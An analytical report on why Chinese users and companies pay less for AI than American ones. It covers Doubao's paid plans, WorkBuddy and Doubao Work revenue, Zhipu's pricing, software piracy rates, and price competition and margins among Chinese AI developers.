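As of 25 July 2026, a month after the launch, ByteDance had not disclosed how many subscribers Doubao had or how much they spent. *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's AI business earns about $4 billion a year, the most that any Chinese company has publicly claimed. That figure combines all of ByteDance's AI income, so it can't be used to check Morgan Stanley's estimate. The high end of the estimate would be more than a third of the total, and the low end less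 than 3%.

ByteDance may not be trying to sell many subscriptions yet. An unnamed source cited in KrASIA's *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns* said the company won't judge Doubao in 2026 by the share of users who pay, and is preparing for returns in 2027 and later. In August it launched a separate office product, Doubao Work, which Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* described as part of a wider shift to workplace AI. A low share of paying users in the first year would therefore be weak evidence about what Chinese users would pay after a serious sales effort.

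Charging doesn't appear to have driven users away. Doubao lost about 6 million monthly users in May, when news of the prices spread, leaving it with 330 million, according to the tracker AI产品榜, cited in 第一财经's *豆包将推付费版，第三方称上月月活首次下滑* (2026). Another tracker, QuestMobile, counted 345 million in March and 382 million in June, a rise of about a tenth. The two trackers count users differently, so their figures can't be combined to show a fall and then a recovery. For Qwen, AI产品榜 counted 234 million users in May, while QuestMobile counted 167 million in June.

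Doubao's users can also switch to free rivals. DeepSeek, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao all remained free in July. Analysts at the bank Nomura expected these companies to watch Doubao before charging, but thought the whole market would eventually move to subscriptions because serving more users costs more.

### One-month subscriptions

Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese users often buy "emergency subscriptions", paying for a month when a project requires it and then cancelling. He also said that Chinese software tools have renewal rates roughly half those of comparable products abroad.

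The difference would have a large effect on income. If the same share of subscribers renews every month, the average subscriber stays for

months = 1 / (1 − renewal rate)

At a monthly renewal rate of 80%, the average subscription lasts five months. At 40%, it lasts 1.7 months, so each new subscriber brings in a third as much. If 3% of Doubao's 345 million users each bought one month of the standard plan in a year, Doubao would earn about $103 million. That is almost exactly the low end of Morgan Stanley's range, but it would take ten times as many payers.

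Zhao, a Beijing-based analyst who follows the industry closely, describes a plausible habit, but the newspaper printed no data with his remark. It isn't clear which products he compared, or whether "half" refers to monthly or yearly renewals. *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* (Zhao, 2026) argues that Chinese consumers expect AI to cost nothing, but it has no renewal figures either. People outside China also make short, small purchases. MiniMax's payers spent an average of about $15 each in nine months, and most of that spending probably came from outside China.

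His description is a reasonable hypothesis about how Chinese users buy AI, but the 50% figure is too uncertain to use in a forecast. The share of Doubao's June subscribers who were still paying in September, or the share who chose the annual plan, would be better evidence. Until ByteDance publishes figures like these, the number of people who have ever paid for Doubao would be a poor guide to its yearly subscription income.

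## What companies pay for AI in the US, China and other regions

Chinese AI developers earn little from consumers. In the first half of 2026, before its paid plans began, ByteDance's Doubao brought in less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to 虎嗅's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026). That is at most $54 million a year, or little more than 1% of the $4 billion ByteDance earns from AI. 虎嗅 estimates that about nine tenths of the total comes from businesses.

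### The size of the software markets

Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, put China's software market at about a quarter of the $237 billion American one, or roughly $59 billion. They attribute the difference to Chinese companies' reluctance to pay for software and their habit of building tools themselves. The article, an excerpt from their book, gives no source for either market's size.

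Other estimates of the Chinese market in 2024 vary widely. *China Software Market Report*, a commercial study, gives $29.6 billion, and another, *Software in China*, gives $133.8 billion.

| Estimate of China's market | Size, $ billion | Compared with $237 billion for the US |
|---|---|---|
| *China Software Market Report* | 29.6 | 13% |
| Ngai and Leung | about 59 | 25% |
| *Software in China* | 133.8 | 56% |

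The highest estimate, $133.8 billion, is 4.5 times the lowest, probably because the studies define software differently. Only $30.9 billion of it is for applications for running a business, such as accounting and customer records. A study that covered mainly those applications would produce an estimate close to the lowest.

Chinese companies' apparent reluctance to pay for software depends on which estimate of the country's software market is used. China's economy is a little under two thirds the size of the American one. If its software market is a quarter the size of the US market, China spends about 40% as much on software as the US does, relative to the size of its economy. The highest estimate raises that to about 90%, but it may include products that the American figure leaves out, so the true gap is probably larger. The estimate of a quarter is plausible but too uncertain to use in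 a forecast of AI spending.

Estimates of the AI market can also include spending that never reaches the leading AI firms. The research firm iiMedia put China's market for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, at $12.1 billion in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). That is more than the roughly $11 billion a year that the six leading Chinese firms earn from all their AI products, so a lot of the spending iiMedia counted must go elsewhere.

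Ngai and Leung compare only China and the US, so their figures don't show whether companies in Europe, Japan or India spend more like American or Chinese ones. OpenAI's count of paying business users is a worldwide total, and app-store estimates leave out the contracts through which companies usually buy AI.

### How companies buy AI

American companies mostly pay for AI through subscriptions for individual employees, called seats, or through API use billed by the token. Seat costs grow with the number of staff, and API costs grow with the amount of work. The Bamboo Works argues that this pricing suits the main uses of AI outside China, such as programming and professional analysis, because a single request can be valuable enough to justify a standard price. Large Chinese deployments are more often used to answer customers' questions, write marketing copy or process documents, which takes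 fewer tokens and brings in less money per request.

Many Chinese companies build their own tools. In a forecast for 2010 that IT Jungle reported, Gartner analyst Hai Hong Swinehart said Chinese companies preferred to use their own staff because it cost less, and that the resulting software quickly became obsolete. Companies that didn't build their own software often paid little for other people's. Bain's *How China's Cloud Market Differs from Others* describes companies so used to paying little or nothing that even a small subscription fee was an extra cost.

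Open-weight models make it easier for companies to build AI software in-house. A company that adapts one itself spends money on salaries and hardware, and none of that money counts as software spending or goes to the model's developer.

Chinese companies that don't want to run a model themselves often use one through a cloud platform. Alibaba's platform, Bailian, offers its own Qwen models alongside those of Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, and charges by the token. The price also covers computing, storage and network access. ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, says it has 49.5% of the Chinese market for models sold through public clouds. Tencent's revenue from selling access to models more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to 虎嗅's *小微日活3000万* (2026). The platform keeps much of this money even when another company made the model.

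Banks, hospitals and government bodies often choose private deployment for data security. The Bamboo Works points out that Chinese companies also tend to approve budgets one project at a time, so a one-off installation is easier to pay for than a subscription. Some companies outside China buy AI by the project too. A mining company in Perth, Australia, had the Chinese developer 01.AI install agents that schedule trains and port traffic and turn suppliers' emails into purchase orders.

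Zhipu depended on private deployment until recently. Its customers were mainly government bodies and state-owned companies, according to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu* (2026), and each installation took a lot of staff time. Investors worried that customers wouldn't renew. Private deployment brought in 534 million yuan in 2025, or 73.7% of Zhipu's revenue, but only about 129 million yuan, or 13.5%, in the first half of 2026. The share fell mostly because API sales grew rapidly. Income from private deployment may also have fallen, although the first half could be a weak season, since Zhipu earned only about a quarter of its 2025 revenue in the first six months of that year.

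Software subscriptions in China have been growing from a small base. China Briefing's *China’s SaaS Market is Booming* reports that subscription sales nearly doubled between 2018 and 2020, to 49.8 billion yuan (about $7 billion). About half of companies paying for AI office tools now combine a basic subscription with charges for extra use, according to iiMedia research cited by 吕 (2026) in *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据，AI办公进入实战期*.

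### A survey of Chinese technology chiefs

Morgan Stanley surveyed chief information officers at Chinese companies for a report published on 13 May 2025. *Has China Gone All In on Open-Source, Open-Weight, and Why?*, an article in the Chinese AI newsletter AI Proem, reports that 83% preferred open-source models because they could adapt them and run them privately, and only 21% would pay a premium for closed-model software. The article doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions.

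The newsletter's heading for these results, "No One Wants To Pay", overstates them. Someone who won't pay extra for a closed model may still pay the normal price for an API or an installation. The respondents said they preferred open models for flexibility, not price. They also expected software to take 40% of their companies' AI budgets in the following year, down from the year before but still more than the 34% for hardware.

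The closest American figures measure payments rather than opinions. Open-weight models receive 4% of companies' model spending, and 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers pay a host for open-weight models. Both figures understate use because they leave out companies that run models on their own machines. Open-weight models are also cheap, so 4% of spending can buy much more than 4% of the tokens.

American companies seem more willing to pay for closed models, but the difference is smaller than 83% versus 4% implies. The two groups also face different choices. Chinese companies have no official access to GPT or Claude, so a Chinese executive who turned down a premium in 2025 was mostly turning down Chinese closed models, and might answer differently about American ones.

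### Where Chinese developers' income comes from

The survey asked what executives would do. By mid-2026, developers' revenue gave a better indication of what their customers were doing. 虎嗅 collected these figures in August:

| Developer | Annualised revenue | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion | July 2026 | All AI income, probably about nine tenths from businesses |
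| Alibaba | 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) | May 2026 | Models, and also computing power, industry projects and government work |
| Zhipu | $1 billion | July 2026 | API sales and a subscription for programmers |
| DeepSeek | $400–500 million | July 2026 | About nine tenths from its API |
| Moonshot AI | Over $300 million | June 2026 | More than 70% from its API |

The table shows that the leading developers can earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year with very few consumer subscriptions. It doesn't show how much Chinese businesses pay, because some API customers are individual programmers and others are outside China.

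### WorkBuddy and Doubao Work

The clearest evidence that Chinese companies will pay comes from two AI agents for office work. One is Tencent's WorkBuddy, which launched in March 2026 and added an edition for companies in June. The basic version is free, and heavy users buy more tokens as needed. By November WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users, and 60% of China's 100 largest companies were customers, according to 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026). A large company may count as a customer even if only one department uses the product.

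On 18 November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that WorkBuddy's annualised revenue, based on the previous seven days' sales, had passed $500 million. 吕 calculates that sales that week were about $9.6 million, and notes that the industry usually bases annualised revenue on at least a month of sales.

The week was also unusual, because Tencent had released a new model, Hy4, on 4 November, and a period of free use ended on 15 November. 虎嗅 points out that demand was near a peak. Tencent said third-quarter revenue was more than five times second-quarter revenue, but it didn't give an amount for either quarter.

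Tencent's figure is gross revenue. WorkBuddy runs other companies' models as well as Tencent's own, and Lau described it as the largest customer of almost every Chinese open-weight model. Tencent may run some of these models itself and pay the developers for access to others, but it hasn't said how much it pays them. The payments could matter a great deal to a company like DeepSeek. If they are small, Tencent keeps most of the revenue from these open-weight models.

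Tencent's figure also doesn't show how many people pay. *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用 腾讯市值却创今年新低* (乐天, 2026) reports that Tencent said the paying ratio was rising but gave no number. A small number of heavy users could account for much of the income. Lau said some customers spent as much as 40,000 yuan (nearly $6,000) a month on tokens. About 7,000 customers spending that much would produce the whole $500 million.

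Most WorkBuddy use is probably free or very cheap. The product handles more than 100 trillion tokens a day and earned about $1.37 million a day in the week that Tencent measured, or about 1.4 cents per million tokens. The group of new AI products that includes WorkBuddy cost more to serve than it brought in, which reduced Tencent's gross profit by about 2.1 billion yuan in the third quarter.

Lau gave two reasons why Tencent, long cautious about selling software to Chinese businesses, had changed its mind. AI services run in the cloud, so customers can't pirate them, and WorkBuddy has enough valuable uses in a company to be worth paying for. He compared this with online games in China, where cloud connections stopped piracy and selling individual items let keen players spend far more than others, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上*. Selling tokens lets companies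 that get more value from the product pay more, whereas a fixed subscription charges every customer the same.

ByteDance launched Doubao Work on 25 August 2026. On 18 November, it announced that the product had 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in annual recurring revenue from business customers. *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026) reports the same revenue figure. Annual recurring revenue normally means the yearly value of subscriptions and contracts that a company expects to continue, so a contract signed in November can count for a full year even if the customer has paid for only a few weeks.

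ByteDance's total excludes individual subscribers, which makes it a better measure of business demand than Tencent's, but the company hasn't explained how it calculated the figure. Doubao Work is closely tied to Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software, known abroad as Lark. Feishu already had more than 3 billion yuan of recurring revenue in 2025, and 吕 credits its customer base with much of Doubao Work's rapid growth. If existing Feishu customers moved to contracts that include Doubao Work, some of the 2 billion yuan may be revenue ByteDance already had.

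Feishu's new customers are more convincing evidence of demand for AI. More than nine in ten bought AI products, according to 钛媒体's *飞书发布8.0及团队智能体豆包工作伙伴* (2026), though this figure doesn't show how much they paid.

| | WorkBuddy | Doubao Work |
|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | Over $500 million | Over 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) |
| Basis | One week's sales, scaled up to a year | Annual recurring revenue, method unpublished |
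| Customers included | Individuals and companies, some abroad | Companies only |
| What could inflate it | A peak week, and money owed to other developers | Existing Feishu contracts |

虎嗅's *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (2026) cautions that the two companies' methods may not match, so the totals are a poor guide to which product is ahead. They are better evidence that a market exists. Even if both companies earn only half of what they reported, the two products would bring in about $400 million a year, within eight months of WorkBuddy's launch. Tencent's video-call product, Tencent Meeting, earns less than $250 million after seven years. The American market is still far larger. The full $800 million the two companies reported would be less than 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

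### Zhipu's price rise

Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use rose by 400%, according to Mo and Chen's Reuters report on the company's annual results. With five times as much use at 1.83 times the price, revenue should have risen to about nine times its earlier level.

Zhipu's reported revenue is consistent with that. Its cloud and API sales were 190 million yuan in 2025, and by March 2026 they had reached an annualised 1.7 billion yuan, about nine times as much. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) reports total revenue of 954 million yuan for the first half of 2026. API services made up 86.5% of that, or about 825 million yuan, more than four times the cloud and API sales for all of 2025.

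Use rose despite the higher price. Zhipu released a stronger model, GLM-5, at about the same time, and demand for coding agents, which use many tokens, was growing quickly. Use might have risen even more at the old price if Zhipu had had enough computing power to serve everyone. According to Dolphin Research, Zhipu said on its results call that demand for one of its new subscriptions still exceeded supply. The growth in use at the higher price shows that many customers valued the service well above what they had been paying.

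Customers paid more even though Zhipu publishes the weights of its main models. Some probably lacked the hardware or staff to run them, and some may have been using models whose weights Zhipu hadn't published. This suggests that a developer can give its weights away and still sell access at a higher price.

Zhipu's subscription for programmers had more than 242,000 paying developers in 196 countries by March 2026, and its platform had more than 4 million registered users in 218 countries and regions, but neither figure gives China's share. Zhipu raised the subscription's price by 30% in February and ended discounts on first purchases, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

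The price rise is therefore evidence about Zhipu's customers worldwide, but only weak evidence about Chinese companies. Nine of China's ten largest internet companies use its GLM models, but that doesn't mean they pay for them. They may be buying tokens from Zhipu, running the free weights in their own data centres, or both.

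## Why payment differs between countries

Users in China pay much less for AI than users in the US. Five explanations are common. More than one can be true, but they have different implications for who will pay and for what.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Income and wages | Payment rises with local pay, whatever people's habits |
| Habits formed by piracy and free apps | People avoid paying for digital products in general, even when they can afford them |
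| Competition | Prices stay near cost where several products are about equally good, and rise when supply runs short |
| Procurement and data rules | Companies pay for projects and private installations instead of subscriptions, while consumers behave as they would anyway |
| Quality | People who refuse to pay for a weak product pay for a better one |

### What $20 costs in working time

A tool that saves an hour is worth less where an hour of work is cheaper. At $240 a year, ChatGPT Plus is a very different purchase in these four countries:

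| Country | GDP per person, 2024 | Share taken by a $20 plan | Average hourly pay | Work needed to pay for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $86,000 | 0.3% | $35 | 34 minutes |
| Germany | $56,000 | 0.4% | $28 | 43 minutes |
| China | $13,300 | 1.8% | $5 | 4 hours |
| India | $2,700 | 8.9% | $1.20 | 17 hours |

The pay figures are rough pre-tax estimates based on national wage statistics. China's figure covers urban employees, who earn about $4 an hour at private firms and $7 at state-owned and other larger employers. India's figure leaves out casual labourers, who usually earn less. GDP per person overstates what households can spend, especially in China, where disposable income is less than half of GDP.

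ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month and pays for itself if it saves the average American worker one hour a month. That hour is worth only $5 to the average Chinese worker, who would lose $15. To take the same share of income as it does in the US, Plus would have to cost about $13 in Germany, $3 in China and 60 cents in India. Doubao's cheapest plan costs about $10, more than three times the Chinese figure.

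Tao Tianyu and Guo Hongyun applied this reasoning to companies in an August 2025 article for the technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体). American salaries are so high that a subscription can be worth buying even if it improves efficiency only slightly. Chinese salaries are lower, so the same improvement saves less money. Many Chinese companies also have weak digital systems, and Tao and Guo argue that installing productivity software can cost these companies far more than they would gain.

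Spending on AI tracks income more closely between rich and poor countries than among rich ones. South Korea's GDP per person is less than half that of the US, yet South Koreans had spent nearly as much per resident on ChatGPT's app. Germans had spent a third less per resident than South Koreans, despite having much higher incomes. Something besides income must explain these differences, though the app figures may exaggerate them because they leave out web subscriptions.

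Averages also hide the people most likely to subscribe, such as the online seller who considers Doubao's 200-yuan plan a bargain. Doubao has hundreds of millions of users, so many of them must be able to afford its plans easily. Low average pay doesn't explain why those users don't subscribe.

### Piracy and free apps

Many Chinese computer users had free software long before chatbots, because they used pirated copies. Most of the data on this comes from BSA and IDC, a lobby group for software companies and a market research firm, which published piracy rates every year in the 2000s. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) continues the figures to 2017. The rate covers programs installed on personal computers during a year:

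unlicensed rate = (programs installed − programs legally acquired) / programs installed

Free and open-source programs count as legally acquired.

| Country or territory | 2003 | 2007 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 92% | 82% | 77% | 66% |
| India | 73% | 69% | 63% | 56% |
| South Korea | 48% | 43% | 40% | 32% |
| Taiwan | 43% | 40% | 37% | 34% |
| Germany | 30% | 27% | 26% | 20% |
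| Japan | 29% | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| United States | 22% | 20% | 19% | 15% |

These piracy rates are estimates from an industry that benefits when piracy looks serious. IDC estimated the number of installed programs by multiplying the number of PCs by the average number of programs per PC, a figure based partly on surveys. In 2007 it discovered that small local assemblers had sold many more PCs in China than it had counted. Correcting the count raised China's estimated rate from about 80% to 82%. The ranking of countries is more reliable than any single rate.

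Piracy is generally lower in richer countries, but income doesn't explain all the differences between countries. India was much poorer than China in 2017 and had a lower piracy rate. Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia and Turkey had incomes fairly close to China's, and their piracy rates averaged 53%, 13 percentage points below China's. Either habit or weaker enforcement could explain this gap.

Piracy also fell as incomes rose. China's rate dropped by 26 percentage points between 2003 and 2017, while its GDP per person grew nearly sevenfold in dollar terms. BSA and IDC attributed part of Russia's seven-point fall in 2007 to a 22% rise in disposable income. But Russian police were also pursuing sellers of illegal copies, and China had begun requiring PC makers to install legal operating systems on new machines. The piracy rates alone don't show how much each change contributed.

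Chinese users later became used to free apps. Tao and Guo point out that they grew up with the mobile internet and its "super apps", which combine many services and usually cost nothing. Americans spend more of their online time on PCs, where people are more used to buying separate programs. The Bamboo Works also attributes Chinese users' unwillingness to pay for AI partly to expectations from the mobile internet era, along with the price war between developers.

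The contrast with the US is easy to exaggerate, because most Americans use free AI too. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that only 11.4% of students who used AI at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, paid for any AI service. 虎嗅网 reported that when a blogger in China asked people in May 2026 whether they would pay for Doubao, 88,000 of 91,000 votes were against. The remaining 3.3% is close to the share of ChatGPT users outside the US who pay, which is roughly estimated at just under 4%. Anyone could vote, so the poll is weak evidence either way, but a chatbot can be a commercial success even if 95% of its users never pay.

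### Two sellers with the same product

Competition can keep revenue low even when people value a product highly. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay up to $10 a month for a chatbot that costs $2 a month per person to serve. A single seller could charge $10, take in $10,000 a month and keep $8,000 after serving costs.

Suppose a second company offers an equally good chatbot at the same price. Each has 500 customers and keeps $4,000. If one cuts its price to $9, it wins all 1,000 customers and keeps $7,000. The rival's best reply is to charge $8. The price cuts continue until both charge about $2, and the two companies take in about $2,000 in total for a chatbot that customers together still value at $10,000.

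In another country, 1,000 people might be willing to pay only $3 each. Two equal sellers would also push the price down to $2 there, and total revenue would again be $2,000. Revenue alone wouldn't show which country's people valued the chatbot more. If one seller's parent company earned $2 per user from another business, such as advertising or cloud computing, it could give the chatbot away. The other seller would have to match that price, and chatbot revenue would be zero in both countries.

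A better product changes the result. If people would pay $15 for one chatbot and $10 for the other, and the weaker one costs $2, the better one can charge just under $7. At that price, buyers get slightly more value for their money from the better chatbot. In general:

highest price = rival's price + extra value of the better product

Real markets are less extreme, since some people stay with a product out of habit or because their files are in it. But the formula helps explain why many Americans buy ChatGPT Plus although they can use DeepSeek for free. They believe ChatGPT is worth at least $20 a month more. Chinese users mostly choose among domestic products, which have differed little. *China's AI* (Chang, 2025) reports that media tests in October 2023 found the country's leading models almost indistinguishable, down to their interfaces. By July 2024 China had more than 300 large models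 online.

The price war of May 2024 followed the pattern in the example. ByteDance launched its model at a price that Chang puts at 0.7% of the industry average. Alibaba then cut some prices by up to 97%, and within hours Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses, according to Fortune (2024). The speech-technology company iFlytek cut its prices the next day. Chang, who worked in the industry, says prices were no longer related to costs at all.

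By 2026 Chinese developers were charging more than it cost to serve their models, but their margins were thinner than Anthropic's. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) estimates gross margins of about 65% for Anthropic, 45% for DeepSeek, 26% for Zhipu and 18% for MiniMax, according to 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). At those margins, Anthropic takes in about $2.86 for each dollar of direct costs, and MiniMax about $1.22.

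These margins allow a rough estimate of how much of the price gap comes from competition. UBS puts Chinese API prices at 10 to 20% of foreign ones and Chinese API margins at 20 to 40%, according to TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026). At the middle of both ranges, a Chinese provider charges $1.50 for a job that costs $10 on a foreign model, and about $1.05 of that is the cost of serving. If the Chinese provider earned Anthropic's margin, it would charge $3. Lower costs would then explain the drop from $10 to $3, and thinner margins the drop from $3 to $1.50. On this estimate, competition halves the price, but lower costs reduce it more. The effect of competition may be smaller still, because thin margins can have other causes, such as less efficient chips.

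Consumers can also choose between similar products. Some light users left Doubao for free rivals in May 2026 because they feared that it would later charge for basic features, according to 第一新声's *豆包开始收费，68元到5088元一档* (2026), though the article gives no figures. KrASIA adds that Chinese users don't seem especially loyal to any one AI product, and that the average Doubao user spends ten minutes a day on it.

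Customers outside China are sensitive to price too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI. The sample is small and the question was hypothetical.

### Company budgets and data rules

Chinese companies' preference for private deployment and one-off projects affects which vendors they hire as well as how they pay. Chang counts 498 tenders for uses of large models in the first half of 2024, and Zhipu, Baidu, iFlytek and Huawei won the most. He argues that a start-up can win business contracts only if it has personal connections at the client or extremely rare technology.

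Data rules also make it harder to offer consumer products in China. Companies whose AI services could influence public opinion must register them with the country's internet regulator and, in some cases, pass a security assessment. Foreign companies would have to do the same for their chatbots.

These practices do more to explain how Chinese companies pay than how much they spend. A bank that spends $1 million on an installation is willing to pay, but its money may go to a systems integrator or hardware supplier and never appear as AI subscription revenue. American banks also have to protect customer data, yet many buy closed models through cloud companies they trust.

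Zhipu's shift from private deployment to API sales suggests that the barrier to cloud services is weakening. By June, 200 companies were each using more than a trillion tokens a year on ByteDance's Volcano Engine, twice as many as six months earlier, according to 虎嗅网. Large customers will send work to outside servers when the service is useful enough, though government bodies may be slower to change. Procurement rules don't affect whether individuals, such as students, buy Doubao.

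### Paying for ChatGPT but not Doubao

Some Chinese users pay for foreign AI but not for domestic AI. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025) describes interviews with Chinese university students, five of whom paid for ChatGPT. None paid for a Chinese chatbot, although domestic plans started at 49 yuan, well below the price of ChatGPT Plus. One student called ChatGPT "quite worth the money" because it had helped with their studies. Another used the free version of a Chinese chatbot because it met their basic needs.

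The Shenzhen fund employee who preferred ChatGPT to Doubao gave much the same answer. People willing to buy a foreign product that its maker doesn't sell in their country don't object to paying for software in general. But five students and one fund employee are too few to show how common this attitude is, and people who go to the trouble of getting ChatGPT are unlikely to be typical.

Doubao's testers told reporters that the paid version was too similar to the free one, that it made factual errors and that they had to queue for more than two minutes at busy times. But the paid version was faster in one comparison that 第一新声 describes, taking 6 minutes to analyse a month of articles and make a presentation, while the free version took 32.

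Whether people need a product's paid features may matter as much as the product's quality. According to 虎嗅网, most of Doubao's users are students and older people, who have little use for the office features it charges for. Professionals who need such features often think Doubao isn't good enough at them. A better model might win over the professionals, but retired people would still have little use for office features.

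### What Chinese buyers do pay for

Chinese users are used to free apps, but they do pay for digital products. China has one of the world's largest games markets, and players there spent more than 300 billion yuan (over $40 billion) on games in 2024. Most of the popular games are free to start, and players can spend as much or as little as they like on items or extras later.

People have also paid to learn about AI. From January 2023, the video blogger Li Yizhou sold 250,000 subscriptions to an online course, *AI Course for Everyone*, for 50 million yuan in total. That is 200 yuan each, or the price of nearly three months of Doubao's standard plan. Chang attributes the course's success to anxiety about falling behind. He also says Li pretended that only six places were left, so the sales don't reliably measure how much buyers valued the course.

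In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports from Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 that Chinese consumers and businesses "demonstrably pay" for video generation, while text and general assistants earn little inside China. Developers limit free use of video because it takes a lot of computing, and the customer's alternative is often to hire a film crew. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 brought in so much business that Volcano Engine reached ten times its full-year target for token revenue in the first quarter, according to 虎嗅网, though a result that far above target also suggests that the target was low.

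Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, earned more than $100 million in 2025. More than 70% of that came from overseas, according to TMTPost, and the rest from customers in China.

Office agents have since changed part of what Graylin described. Companies pay for WorkBuddy and Doubao Work, although both mostly do work that involves text.

Zhipu raised its prices during a shortage of computing power, which fits two of the explanations. One is competition, since rivals can't undercut a seller if they lack the chips to serve its customers. The other is quality, which fits equally well because Zhipu's model had also improved.

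### Whether the difference is cultural

Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in a 2026 Taipei Times column on open-source AI that China has a tech culture that "famously refuses to pay for software". She gave no data for this remark, but other evidence is consistent with it. China's piracy rate was higher than those of countries with similar incomes, and Poe Zhao described low renewal rates for Chinese software. BSA and IDC also suggested that piracy is harder to reduce in some societies because people there see creative work as a common good. If this view is right, payment will stay low even after incomes rise and weaker competitors disappear.

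Tao and Guo think the reluctance to pay comes from China's social structure, including cheap labour, and from an internet industry that used investors' money to give services away, rather than from national values. Most of the difference, then, comes from income and competition. Their evidence is mainly from interviews with twelve independent developers, five community moderators and seven investors, who can describe poor sales better than they can explain them. One developer's product attracted tens of thousands of users in a month but fewer than ten paying subscribers. Tao and Guo conclude that the cultural reluctance to pay may be difficult to undo in the short term, so they disagree with Thorbecke mainly about its cause.

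Tao and Guo's explanation fits the evidence better. In 2017, Taiwan and Hong Kong had unlicensed software rates of 34% and 38%, close to France's 32% and far below mainland China's 66%. Both share much of the mainland's cultural heritage, but they had higher incomes and different laws. Piracy on the mainland also fell by more than a quarter in 14 years, which is fast for a deep cultural trait. People who pay for games, video and office agents don't object to paying for digital products in general.

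People may still have a narrower habit of expecting ordinary chat to be free. The available evidence can't separate the effect of that habit from the effect of competition, because Chinese users have always had a good free chatbot to choose. It also can't fully separate the effects of competition and quality, because the price a developer can charge depends on how much better its product is than the free ones. Income clearly limits what most people in China and India can pay, but it doesn't explain why many well-paid users don't subscribe. Procurement rules mainly affect the form of business spending.

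Nomura predicts that the other Chinese chatbots will start charging, which would help show whether competition or habit keeps more people from paying. If Qwen, DeepSeek and Yuanbao all limited their free versions and the share of people who paid for any chatbot rose sharply, competition would have been keeping that share down. If the share barely moved among professionals who can afford the plans, habit would be the better explanation. A faster test would be to offer people in Shanghai and Chicago the same chatbots at prices adjusted for local pay, with no free option, and compare how many buy.

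## How AI companies earn money where few users pay

Few people in China pay for chatbots, so developers there have to earn money from the users they already have. Gertz and Kilcrease's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists companies, consumers and governments as possible buyers. An AI company can also use its models to earn more from another business it runs. ByteDance and Alibaba can do this because they sell advertising and cloud computing, but a firm that sells only models can't.

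What a company keeps from each sale depends heavily on what it sells:

| What the company sells | Company and period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 4.7% |
| Platform for businesses and developers | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 69.4% |
| Private deployment | Zhipu, 2025 | 48.8% |
| API access | Zhipu, 2025 | 18.9% |
| API access | Zhipu, January to June 2026 | 24.6% |
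| API access | DeepSeek, V4 models | 70–80% |
| Video generation | ByteDance, Seedance | 70% |

The MiniMax and Zhipu margins come from the companies' accounts. DeepSeek's is an estimate in 张's description of Epoch AI's report, and Seedance's comes from the Chinese business outlet LatePost, which 钛媒体 cites.

### Subscriptions to consumer apps

Subscribers to a consumer app pay the developer directly or through an app store that takes a commission. Their payments also have to cover the cost of serving users who don't pay. MiniMax's apps had about 15 users for each one who paid. In the first nine months of 2025, the apps made only about $1.8 million in gross profit on $38 million in revenue, while the company's business platform made about $10.7 million on $15.4 million.

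Low prices made this worse. The standard plan for MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo, cost as little as 55 yuan (about $8) a month, less than half the price of ChatGPT Plus.

AI Proem's *Part II*, based on conversations with people in the Chinese industry, argues that subscriptions are still the best long-term model. Most chatbot subscribers would use few tokens, just as most Spotify subscribers listen to very little of its catalogue, so a flat fee could leave a good margin.

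The profit from a flat monthly subscription depends on light users subscribing. Suppose 100 people pay 68 yuan a month. Eighty of them cost 10 yuan each to serve and the other 20 cost 150 yuan each. The developer takes in 6,800 yuan and spends 3,800, for a margin of 44%. Now suppose 60 of the light users switch to a free chatbot. Revenue falls to 2,720 yuan but costs fall only to 3,200, because the heavy users remain, so the developer loses money. Usage limits reduce this risk, but they also annoy the customers who value the product most.

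### Shopping through Doubao

ByteDance can earn money from Doubao's users without charging them, because it also owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Merchants sold about 2.4 trillion yuan ($360 billion) of goods on Douyin in the first half of 2026. When someone asks Doubao what to buy, its answer can include products from Douyin's shops. By October 2026, answers could also include live-streams of sellers showing the products, and users could order without leaving Doubao. The merchant pays a commission on each sale.

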